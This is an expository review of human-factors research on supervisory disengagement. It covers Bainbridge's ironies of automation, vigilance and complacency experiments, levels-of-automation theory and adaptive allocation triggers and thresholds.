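# Adaptive automation and function allocation as remedies for supervisory disengagement

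## What supervisory disengagement is and which designs are meant to prevent it

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated system and steps in when needed instead of doing the task directly. Examples include airline pilots during much of a flight, operators in power stations and chemical plants and, more recently, drivers of cars that steer and hold their speed by themselves. Supervisory disengagement is the supervisor's loss of attention, understanding or readiness to act while the automation works. Reliable automation encourages disengagement because the longer nothing goes wrong, the less reason a person has to keep checking, even though the supervisor is there to handle the rare failure.

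### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known formulation of the problem is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable, she argued, automates as much of their work as possible but still leaves them the tasks that could not be automated. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer gives little thought to supporting them. The operator must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the operator's ability to do both.

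Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating. The fine timing this requires fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Taking over also requires diagnosis, which depends on knowledge that people retrieve easily only if they use it often, and on an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. That understanding takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A supervisor who has to act at once lacks it when something is already wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

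Monitoring is also difficult because the operator must judge whether the computer is working properly, even though the computer was given the job because it does it better. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also suspected that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, which later operators would lack.

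*Ironies of Automation* is an argument built on other people's studies, and it does not measure how large any of these effects are.

### Four separate problems

The "out-of-the-loop problem" is slow or poor recovery from a failure by someone who had been watching instead of acting. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the American research organisation MITRE, quotes a 1997 list by David Kaber and Mica Endsley of four things that can produce it: the vigilance decrement, complacency, loss of situation awareness and decay of manual skill. People often conflate these, although they have different causes and work on different timescales.

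Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Some definitions treat it as a state of mind: Kaber and Endsley called it over-trust, and the US reporting system for aviation incidents uses the term "self-satisfaction". The behavioural definition is easier to test, but a missed failure alone does not show that someone checked too little. Someone who seldom looks at a machine that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss a failure now and then.

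The vigilance decrement is a decline in the detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, and it occurs even without a competing task. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces three early results in which detection fell from about 85% to 75%, or from around 70% to just over 50%, in watches of up to two hours. Missing almost half the signals would be intolerable in a reactor control room, but the watchers still detected more than half. Bainbridge therefore overstated the case in concluding from Mackworth's work that nobody can keep effective watch on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.

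Researchers still dispute why detections decline. In signal detection theory, an observer reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from non-signals, divided by their standard deviation. Detections can fall because d′ shrinks, because the observer has stopped looking, or because the observer has become more reluctant to report, in which case false alarms fall too. According to *The vigilance decrement*, the evidence for a stricter criterion is good, but the evidence for lower sensitivity is contested. The review is clearer about what helps. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

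Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A supervisor can lose it by not looking. Gawron reports an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the leading error, most often because another task had distracted the pilot. A supervisor can also look diligently at every display and still misunderstand what the automation is doing or about to do, which more looking would not correct.

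Skill decay develops much more slowly than complacency or a vigilance decrement, which an hour in a laboratory can reveal. A session that short can show very little about what a pilot will have forgotten after five years of letting the autopilot fly. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, notes that earlier reviews linked longer disuse to greater loss, but based this mostly on studies with short periods of disuse.

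### The complacency experiments

Much of the laboratory work on complacency uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a desktop simulation of aircrew work that Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, described for NASA. It puts four tasks on one screen:

- **Monitoring.** The participant watches two warning lights and four dials, and presses a key when a light changes or a pointer shifts away from the centre of its scale. A missed fault disappears after a preset time.
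- **Tracking.** The participant uses a joystick to hold a drifting target in the middle of a window.
- **Resource management.** Two fuel tanks drain steadily, and the participant switches eight pumps on and off to keep each at 2,500 units. Pumps sometimes fail.
- **Communications.** The participant listens for one call sign among simulated air-traffic messages and retunes the radio as instructed.

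In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a script controls the timing of events, and the experimenter can automate tracking or fuel management. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, see an advantage in tasks that non-pilots can easily understand and perform. The same feature limits how far results apply to a cockpit.

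Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a version without the communications task. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions, tracking and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, detection was very good and the routine's reliability made no difference.

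That pattern suggests that the tasks competed for attention, since an inability to watch would have shown up in the single task as well. It also suggests varying reliability as a remedy, because this seems to have kept people checking. Bainbridge had already warned, however, that making the computer fail more often to hold the operator's attention would lose the operator's trust.

Real automation fails far less often than the 1993 routine did. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman studied the harder case of monitoring for a failure that occurs only once.

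Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, that both novices and experts show it, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Five kinds of design

**Adaptive allocation.** Function allocation means deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. Designers usually decide this once, along with how much of each task to automate. In adaptive automation, the system changes the division during operation in response to a trigger such as the operator's workload, whereas in adaptable automation the operator changes it. Bainbridge describes an early case from 1979 in which the computer took over decisions once one other item was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or three if an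 autopilot was flying. The reverse, handing work back to an operator who has too little to do, is more relevant to disengagement. In both cases the operator has to know the current division of tasks, and switching from watching to controlling takes time.

In **shared control**, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time. For example, a car might steer by applying a gentle force to the wheel, which the driver can follow or resist. This avoids the handovers of traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns doing the task. It also keeps the driver's hands busy, though a driver could presumably learn to let the force do the steering.

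**Periodic manual operation.** The person does the automated task by hand at scheduled times. Bainbridge suggested a short period in each shift, or simulator practice where that is unrealistic. Of these designs, this one addresses skill decay most directly. However, routine manual work gives little practice at emergencies, and a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

**Graded alarms** have more than two states, ranked by likelihood, severity or urgency. The levels of a likelihood alarm show how likely it is that a real problem exists, while a staged alarm escalates as a situation worsens or goes unanswered. Either kind can relieve the supervisor of constant watching and show how much attention an alert deserves. But Bainbridge pointed out that someone still has to notice when the alarm system itself has stopped working.

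An **engagement check** tests whether the supervisor is attentive and responds if not. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) surveyed cars on sale around 2017 and found that most inferred attention from steering or lane position, while one, from Cadillac, used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's system first prompted the driver to put their hands on the wheel, started beeping 15 seconds later, and by 30 seconds was slowing the car and blocking further automatic steering on that drive. People can pass such checks without paying attention. An older check required operators to keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

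### The wider range of solutions

Cabrall and colleagues sorted proposals for keeping supervisors engaged into six areas. Three raters used these areas to classify 34 publications from aviation, power plants, driving and other fields.

| Solution area | Slogan | Example | Share of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid the supervisory role | "just don't do it" | Skip automation that needs constant human oversight | About 5% |
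| 2. Reduce the role objectively | "don't do it as much" | Alternate automatic and manual control | About 50% |
| 3. Reduce the role subjectively | "do it without drivers having to know about it" | Shared control, or automation as a hidden backup | Under 20% |
| 4. Shape the supervisor's behaviour | "make or find drivers who do it better" | Training, selection, game-like rewards | About 50% |
| 5. Support thinking | "focus on internal mental constructs" | Clear displays of the automation's status | About 70% or more |
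| 6. Use the surroundings | "focus on external task/environment factors" | Displays relating the car to traffic ahead | About 70% or more |

The shares show how much research each area has received, not how well the measures work. They are also rough, since all three raters agreed on the main area for only six of the 34 publications. That is better than chance, but not by enough to support precise counts. The scheme covers measures that act in advance, so it excludes the reactive warnings found in cars on sale.

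The first area proposes abolishing supervisory control. Its low share is not very informative, as Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge, because a search for ways of "keeping" attention in supervisory control is unlikely to find papers that want to abolish it. The case for abolition has some merit. After watching video of people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road, Victoria Banks and colleagues argued in 2018 that a person should either be driving or not be driving, with no monitoring role in between. Ford and Waymo had announced plans to skip the intermediate stage. Bainbridge similarly argued that the response to failures that unfold within seconds must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The objection to abolition is practical, since manufacturers had already put partly automated cars on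 the road, and many processes can neither run unattended nor shut down safely on their own.

Critics of the fourth area make the opposite complaint, that it asks too much of people. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue that lapses are inevitable even in soldiers and experienced meditators, and that designers should work around them, with adaptive automation among other means, instead of relying on training or willpower. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding on practice supports a similar conclusion about complacency, but it is not evidence against training for manual skill, where practice is the obvious treatment.

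### What would show that a remedy works

A remedy may improve the supervisor's attention, understanding, recovery from failure or skill, and each needs its own measurement. Detection rates and eye movements give evidence about attention. Questions during a pause can test understanding. Recovery can be measured by how quickly and how well the supervisor handles an actual failure, and skill by how well they do the job with the automation switched off, preferably after months of using it.

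An improvement in one of these does not show an improvement in another. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, so a better-informed supervisor does not necessarily perform better. Involvement can even hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Arye Ephrath in which computer aid made the whole system perform worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

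## Theory of fixed allocation: deciding which tasks people keep

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the worst way to fix an allocation in advance, in which designers automate whatever is feasible and affordable and leave people the rest, as Bainbridge had complained. Researchers have proposed more principled methods since 1951.

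### From the Fitts list to degrees of automation

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine operations, calculating, holding information briefly and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the Fitts list gives each task to whichever side does it better.

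Some of these entries are out of date, since computers now recognise many patterns better than people do. The method also needs extensive data on how well people perform particular tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 1985 verdict that such data did not exist and probably never would. Because the list compares performance one task at a time, it also cannot show whether the tasks left to a person will keep them informed and alert.

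The list also treats each task as belonging wholly to either the person or the machine. In their 1978 work on undersea robots at MIT, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided the range from fully manual to fully automatic into ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a set of options at level 2, narrows it down at level 3 and recommends one option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation only if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and reports afterwards. It always reports at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

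These levels mostly describe decisions. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added four stages at which a machine can help: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) uses the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. The aid acquires information by detecting and displaying nearby aircraft, and analyses it by picking out the most likely threat. At the decision stage it might offer a choice between climbing and turning left (a low level of automation) or order a climb (a high level). The pilot may then fly the climb by hand or leave it to an autopilot.

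The degree of automation combines the two scales. It rises when the machine covers later stages or has more authority within a stage. This ranks systems only roughly. The theory doesn't determine whether a system with a high level of automation at an early stage is more automated than one with a low level at a late stage.

### The middle degree and the lumberjack

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris argued in 1995 for an intermediate level of automation, as a compromise between full automation, which can leave people out of the loop, and manual work, which can overload them. Someone who still makes part of the decision has a reason to keep up with the situation, while the machine takes over enough of the work to be useful. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) offers some support. In that experiment, the computer found and identified a target while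 the pilot kept control of weapon release, and pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation.

Wickens and colleagues predict that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but makes recovery worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. People look less at what the machine is handling and remember less about actions they did not choose themselves. Whether a good compromise exists depends on how the benefits and recovery each change as automation increases. If recovery stayed level until automation was nearly complete, a designer could get most of the benefit without making recovery worse.

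Wickens describes a test in which participants used three camera views to steer a simulated robot arm around hazards. They steered by hand without help, by hand with an orange line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. Participants practised for several hours and then completed six trials without faults. On the seventh, the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates, so that the path led into a table. Participants using the autopilot had performed best in the routine trials but recovered worst from this error. The guidance line alone improved routine performance and did little harm when it was wrong, which is roughly what advocates of a middle degree of automation would hope for.

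### What the meta-analysis found

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each one by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, treating them as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1 when the rankings agree completely to −1 when one reverses the other, and averaged the results across experiments.

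| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Performance on that task after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Performance on other tasks after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | none |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
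| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The averages fit the lumberjack prediction, but only the benefit to routine performance is secure. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, putting those for recovery and awareness above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. If only the most automated of three conditions differs from the others, tau is 0.82 whether the difference is small or large.

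The loss seemed to occur mostly when automation went beyond analyzing information to making decisions. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of that boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore advised designers who worry about recovery to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They rejected the rule that a middle degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which the benefits came without a loss.

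The advice is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 deserves less weight than it might seem to. Judging by the results for individual experiments, only two of the six measured recovery, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. The boundary may also lie one stage earlier. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that a decision-maker risks becoming a passive supervisor once AI replaces their analysis.

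### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 that the other four gave almost no support for the predicted trade-off. This is partly because they hardly tested it. Only one of them measured recovery, and that experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no significant effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a more realistic experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant, run in 2002 at the Halden research laboratory in Norway. Eight crews each worked through four scenarios using a computerised procedure system, once manually and once at each of three increasing degrees of automation. In every scenario, one of the plant's pressure relief valves stuck open during a test, and the crew were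 supposed to block it by closing a second valve. A later disturbance and reactor shutdown made the fault matter again.

More automation did not significantly affect workload, response time or handling of the fault. Situation awareness rose, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. The upward trend had a p-value of 0.01, although *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives a weaker 0.05 for the overall comparison of the four conditions. But the operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased.

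In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that those ratings deserved more weight, and that the experiment had not tested their prediction because a valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve fault management if it keeps working. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve kept the procedure system from moving to its next step, so the operators did lose its help.

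This disagreement over what counts as a failure led to *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Jamieson and Skraaning argued that definitions had been too narrow or too broad to test predictions properly. They wanted experiments to include cases such as automation that works as designed but acts on false sensor readings. The article drew fifteen published commentaries. In one, *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to go further and study how a whole system of people and machines responds. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, none of the fifteen defended the usual laboratory failure, in which a function stops suddenly and without explanation, as typical of real work. If so, the criticism also affects the meta-analysis, whose recovery figures come from complete breakdowns of that kind.

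The awareness result is the more vulnerable part of the nuclear study. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that knowing a valve's position is important is different from knowing whether the valve is open. By the end of a scenario, operators may also have worked out what they had not understood when the fault began. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions would disrupt the work, and that the meta-analysis itself accepted errors as indirect signs of lost awareness. Both points are fair, but importance ratings still do not measure what operators knew at the time.

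Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference in recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), using data from two further scenarios. They again found no effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and reported a power of 0.94 for this analysis. That answers much of the complaint about numbers, though power always depends on the effect size one expects. A bigger gap is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show or rule out a trade-off. An earlier experiment in a French simulator did measure it, and found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient with no effect on recovery, awareness or workload. But Jamieson and Skraaning note that its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the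 automated procedures.

The nuclear results cast doubt on whether the lumberjack effect holds in every workplace, but they do not show that professionals are immune to it. Crews who met a stuck valve in all four scenarios had good reason to expect one after the first, and Wickens expects the greatest harm when a first failure takes people by surprise.

### Does allocation describe the work at all?

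Jamieson and Skraaning also object more broadly that levels of automation do not correspond to much in real workplaces. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that wrote explicit levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that do not fit a single scale. In their own laboratory, they tried to check expert ratings of six nuclear scenarios against records of what the automatic devices had done, but the results were inconclusive because almost any ranking was possible depending on the formula. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the scheme in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some doubts about its use in design.

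Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that moving a task from person to machine changes the rest of the work, and that people adapt their skills and routines in response. (MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list.) An autopilot removes the task of holding a course, but adds the tasks of programming it, checking its mode and anticipating what it will do. Dekker and Woods would therefore ask how to make people and machines "get along together" rather than who should do what.

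Defenders of the research tradition have replied more directly to a related criticism, Dekker and Erik Hollnagel's 2004 critique of the concept of situation awareness. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) says that Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan "thoroughly debunked" this critique in 2008. Even if they did, defending the concept does not answer the objection to simple substitution. The stage model partly answers that objection, since it allows for shared tasks and its authors expect automation to change what people attend to. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also have doubts about allocation, complain that Dekker and Woods's writing offers little that an experiment could test.

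The critique is persuasive about prediction, because nobody can work out the demands of a new job by subtracting the automated tasks from the old one. But designers still have to allocate tasks. Even a designer who attends only to cooperation must decide whether a collision-avoidance aid orders the climb or leaves the choice to the pilot.

### What a fixed allocation can do for engagement

With a fixed allocation, a designer can leave a person the decisions that require an up-to-date understanding of the situation. The robot-arm experiment and, more weakly, the meta-analysis suggest that this helps when automation fails. However, it gives up some of the benefit of automation during routine operation, which may be hard to justify if failures are rare and mild.

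People need to stay busy with the task they may have to take over, not just with any task. When only some tasks are automated, the manual ones can compete with the automated one for attention, as in the complacency experiments. People can also create this competition themselves by taking up other tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who did so had less situation awareness than in manual driving, both in highly automated cars and with cruise control that managed only speed and distance. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies showing many more glances away from the road and others showing a workload similar to manual driving.

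Better displays may reduce the drawbacks of a high degree of automation without changing the allocation. Wickens reports a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience who used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Half also had a display with a side view of the aircraft's heights. When the aid first gave bad advice, which would have sent one aircraft into the path of another, the group with the extra display resolved far more of the conflicts, and they answered more questions about the traffic correctly. They also did slightly better in routine work. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", though the study did not test what happens when a lower degree of automation fails.

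A display of this kind helps only if the operator looks at it, and a fixed allocation does not change when they stop looking. It assigns the same tasks regardless of how busy or tired the operator is. It also does nothing to preserve skill at the automated tasks, because the operator never performs them.

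## Theory of adaptive allocation: deciding when tasks change hands

Adaptive automation can reallocate tasks when an operator is overloaded or has stopped paying attention, so its designer has to decide which tasks should change hands and when. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, describes how to make these changes as perhaps the most critical question facing designers. In many adaptive systems, the operator can also reallocate tasks.

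### The control loop

An adaptive system works as a feedback loop, much like a thermostat:

1. **Measure.** The system records something about the operator, the work or the machine, such as how far a pilot strays from the intended course.
2. **Estimate.** Software turns the measurement into an estimate of the operator's state, such as a workload score.
3. **Compare.** It checks the estimate against an invoking threshold, the value at which a change is due.
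4. **Reallocate.** The system moves a task between person and machine, or changes how much of it the machine does. According to Prinzel, researchers agree that adaptive automation can operate anywhere from level 3 to level 9 of Sheridan's ten levels.
5. **Inform.** A display or sound tells the operator who now does what.

The loop then starts again under the new division of tasks, which can alter the measurement. If the trigger is a pilot's steering error, the system can no longer measure that error once the autopilot is steering. It then needs another signal of when the pilot is ready to steer again.

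The last step may include asking permission. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the usual view that the pilot should act as an executive who consents to each change. The system would act without consent only if waiting would have immediate, dire consequences. Consent keeps the pilot aware of the current allocation, but answering the request adds work for a pilot who may already be overloaded. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems are more effective when they follow rules of etiquette similar to those among human crew members.

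### What can trigger a change

The simplest trigger is a command from the operator, who then knows about the change and can consider things that no sensor records. But William Rouse, an early theorist of adaptive aids, argued in 1988 that the aid would probably have to start the change, because the person who needs help already has too much to do. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, an experiment by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, participants who had to switch the automation on themselves reported a higher workload, which fits Rouse's argument. A disengaged operator, by contrast, may not realise anything is wrong. However, Bailey and colleagues also cite studies in which operators strongly preferred to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. If that preference lasted through long hours of routine work, it would protect against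 disengagement.

The system can instead respond to the operator's state, inferred from brain activity, heart rate variability or pupil size. These signals are available continuously, even when the operator is thinking hard but doing little, which makes them attractive for supervisory control, where a person may go a long time without touching anything. However, they are indirect, so a sign that someone is alert does not show that they are thinking about the automation.

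Performance is closer to what the designer cares about. The system compares the operator's actions with predicted actions and treats a large deviation as a sign of strain. Critics object that this requires a massive database of operator performance. The method also reacts only after performance has begun to suffer, and a supervisor who mostly watches does little that can be measured.

Some triggers do not depend on the operator. They may be based on the state of the system or its work, as in the 1979 scheme that Bainbridge described, where the computer took over decisions once enough items were waiting. They may also be based on events, such as the appearance of an enemy aircraft. Event triggers are predictable, and designers can fit them to existing tactics and procedures. However, the same event may overwhelm one pilot and leave another with time to spare, and the system would respond the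 same way to both. A clock can also serve as an event trigger, which makes periodic manual operation the simplest case of adaptive allocation.

Hybrid triggers combine several of these. For example, a system might take over a task only if a threat has appeared and the pilot's performance has dropped. This reduces false triggers, but it adds thresholds to set and makes the system's behaviour harder for the operator to predict.

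Models of the operator are a way of carrying out the estimation step, although researchers often list them as a further kind of trigger. A model combines the state of the system, outside events, the actions expected of the operator and their past behaviour. Its main attraction is that it could predict an overload before performance suffers, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on the quality of the model.

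### Relieving and re-engaging are different jobs

Advocates of adaptive automation have promised that it will help both overloaded operators, who need the machine to do more, and underloaded ones, who need it to do less. Rouse's rule for overload is that help should increase when demands grow so high that performance would otherwise become unacceptable. Prinzel quotes this rule and, on the same page, says that adaptive automation promises to enhance vigilance, maintain manual skill and increase involvement in the task. The two promises still appear together in O'Hara and Higgins, who name poor performance and high workload as typical triggers and report that the literature presents adaptive automation as a promising remedy for complacency and loss of skill.

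Prinzel describes systems in which the pilot normally does the task by hand and the automation takes over only when demands exceed the pilot's capabilities. If overload comes in short bursts, the pilot will spend most of the time flying, which should maintain skill and involvement. This is only a partial answer, because it fails where automation is the normal state, as on a long airline flight. A rule that responds only to overload will never return tasks to the operator there, because the operator is never overloaded.

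The theory's origins help explain the oversight. Parasuraman and colleagues were writing about advanced fighter aircraft, where they noted that boredom might be less of a problem than in automated airliners.

A system could apply both rules, adding automation when the operator's workload is too high and removing it when the workload is too low. Bailey and colleagues describe brain-signal systems that aim to keep engagement at a moderate level in this way. But operators can also be disengaged when their workload is high. In the complacency experiments, the people who missed the automation's failures were those with other tasks to do, so a workload measure would have shown them as heavily loaded. A system following Rouse's rule might then have automated more of their work, while one designed to prevent complacency would have returned the neglected task and, to avoid overloading them, taken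 over another.

Performance triggers are similarly ambiguous. An operator who misses a warning light could have been too busy to respond or could have stopped watching, and the two explanations call for opposite changes. A hybrid trigger could help distinguish them by also measuring the operator's workload at the time. It would help less with maintaining skill, which fades over months or years and doesn't show up in measures of momentary workload. A schedule or a record of each operator's recent practice seems a better trigger for that.

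### Setting the thresholds

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that design guidelines for adaptive automation had to rest mostly on "armchair" analysis and on experience with other automated systems. In 2020, O'Hara and Higgins still found relatively few guidelines for its detailed design. But simple arithmetic shows why the choice of threshold matters.

Suppose a system scores workload from 0 to 100 every ten seconds. It automates a task when the score is above 70 and returns it to the operator when the score is below 70. The operator starts with the task, and the scores are 68, 72, 69, 73, 66 and 71. The variation may be only noise around a steady workload of about 70, but each new score crosses the threshold, so the task changes hands five times in 50 seconds, and the operator would have to keep track of every change.

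Engineers deal with this problem with two thresholds, an arrangement called hysteresis. If the system automates the task only above 80 and returns it only below 60, the same six scores cause no changes.

The gap between the thresholds also has to be larger than the change in workload that the reallocation causes. Otherwise the task can cycle between operator and machine, even if the measurements are perfect. Suppose doing the task by hand adds 25 points to the score. When an operator reaches 82, the system gives the task to the machine and the score drops to 57. That is below 60, so the system returns the task and the score goes back to 82. If the task adds only 15 points, the score drops to 67 and the task stays with the machine.

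A minimum dwell time also limits switching, by blocking further changes for a set period after each one. With the single threshold of 70 and a dwell time of 30 seconds, the system automates the task at the second reading, ignores the next two, returns the task at the fifth and ignores the sixth, making two changes instead of five. A dwell time also helps when there are two thresholds, because scores that swing widely enough to cross both, such as between 55 and 85, would otherwise cause a change at every reading.

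| Rule | Changes for scores of 68, 72, 69, 73, 66, 71 |
|---|---|
| One threshold at 70 | 5 |
| One threshold at 70, with a 30-second dwell time | 2 |
| Thresholds at 60 and 80 | 0 |

Each of these measures makes the system slower to respond when the operator's state really changes. If workload climbs by one point every two seconds, it takes 20 seconds to rise from 70 to 80. If it levels off at 78, the operator gets no help. If workload jumps to 90 when the operator has had a task back for only five seconds, a 30-second dwell time means waiting another 25 seconds for relief. Averaging the measurements also delays the response. Bailey and colleagues calculated their brain-signal index over the previous 20 seconds, so ten seconds after a sudden change, half the data still came from before it.

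The acceptable delay depends on the system's purpose. Twenty seconds may be far too long for a pilot who is losing control of a situation. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 experiment, so a system meant to counter it can wait a minute or two for a clear signal. A designer with both aims could make the system quick to take work away and slow to give it back, but it may then never give the work back. In the example with the 15-point task, the operator's score stays at 67, and the machine keeps the task as long as the score is above 60.

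### A learning model of complacency

Thresholds determine when a task returns to the operator, but they do not explain why getting it back should help or how long the operator should keep it. The psychologists Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky addressed the first question in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). They thought that experiments had given the field a good understanding of the circumstances that produce and prevent complacency, but that it lacked a strong psychological theory. Their computer model reproduces four known results: complacency, the effect of varying the automation's reliability, the effect of task complexity and the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator.

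A connectionist model is a network of simple units joined by links whose strengths change with experience. The example below uses a single link and invented numbers to show how such a network could become complacent and recover. The published model is more elaborate.

The strength of the link between seeing a fault and correcting it represents how readily the operator responds. It starts at 1 because the operator has been doing the task by hand. Once the task is automated, the machine corrects the faults and the operator learns that seeing one requires no action. If each fault the machine handles weakens the link by a tenth of its current strength, the strength falls to 0.35 after ten faults and 0.12 after twenty. If the automation then misses a fault, the operator will probably miss it too.

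Manual control reverses this decline because the operator must again respond to faults they see. Each fault they correct closes a tenth of the gap between the link's current strength and 1, so ten corrected faults raise the strength from 0.12 to 0.69. The decline resumes when the automation takes over again.

This simple version has consequences for the length and timing of manual spells:

- **Length.** Returns diminish. In the example, the first five faults raise the strength by 0.36 and the next five by only 0.21.
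- **Timing.** For the same total amount of manual work, short and frequent spells prevent the worst lapses. If the operator handles ten faults after every forty that the machine handles, the strength eventually falls to about 0.01 before each manual spell. If the operator handles two after every eight, it never falls below about 0.13. The price is a lower peak, of 0.29 instead of 0.65.
- **Content.** The number of faults matters, and the number of minutes does not. A manual spell in which nothing goes wrong would not strengthen the link at all, so a very reliable process would need simulated faults.

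In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, a half-hour break or a telephone call was enough to restore detection, so a period of manual control might help simply by interrupting the monotony. If so, it should work even when there are no faults to correct. If it works only when there are faults, learning is the better explanation.

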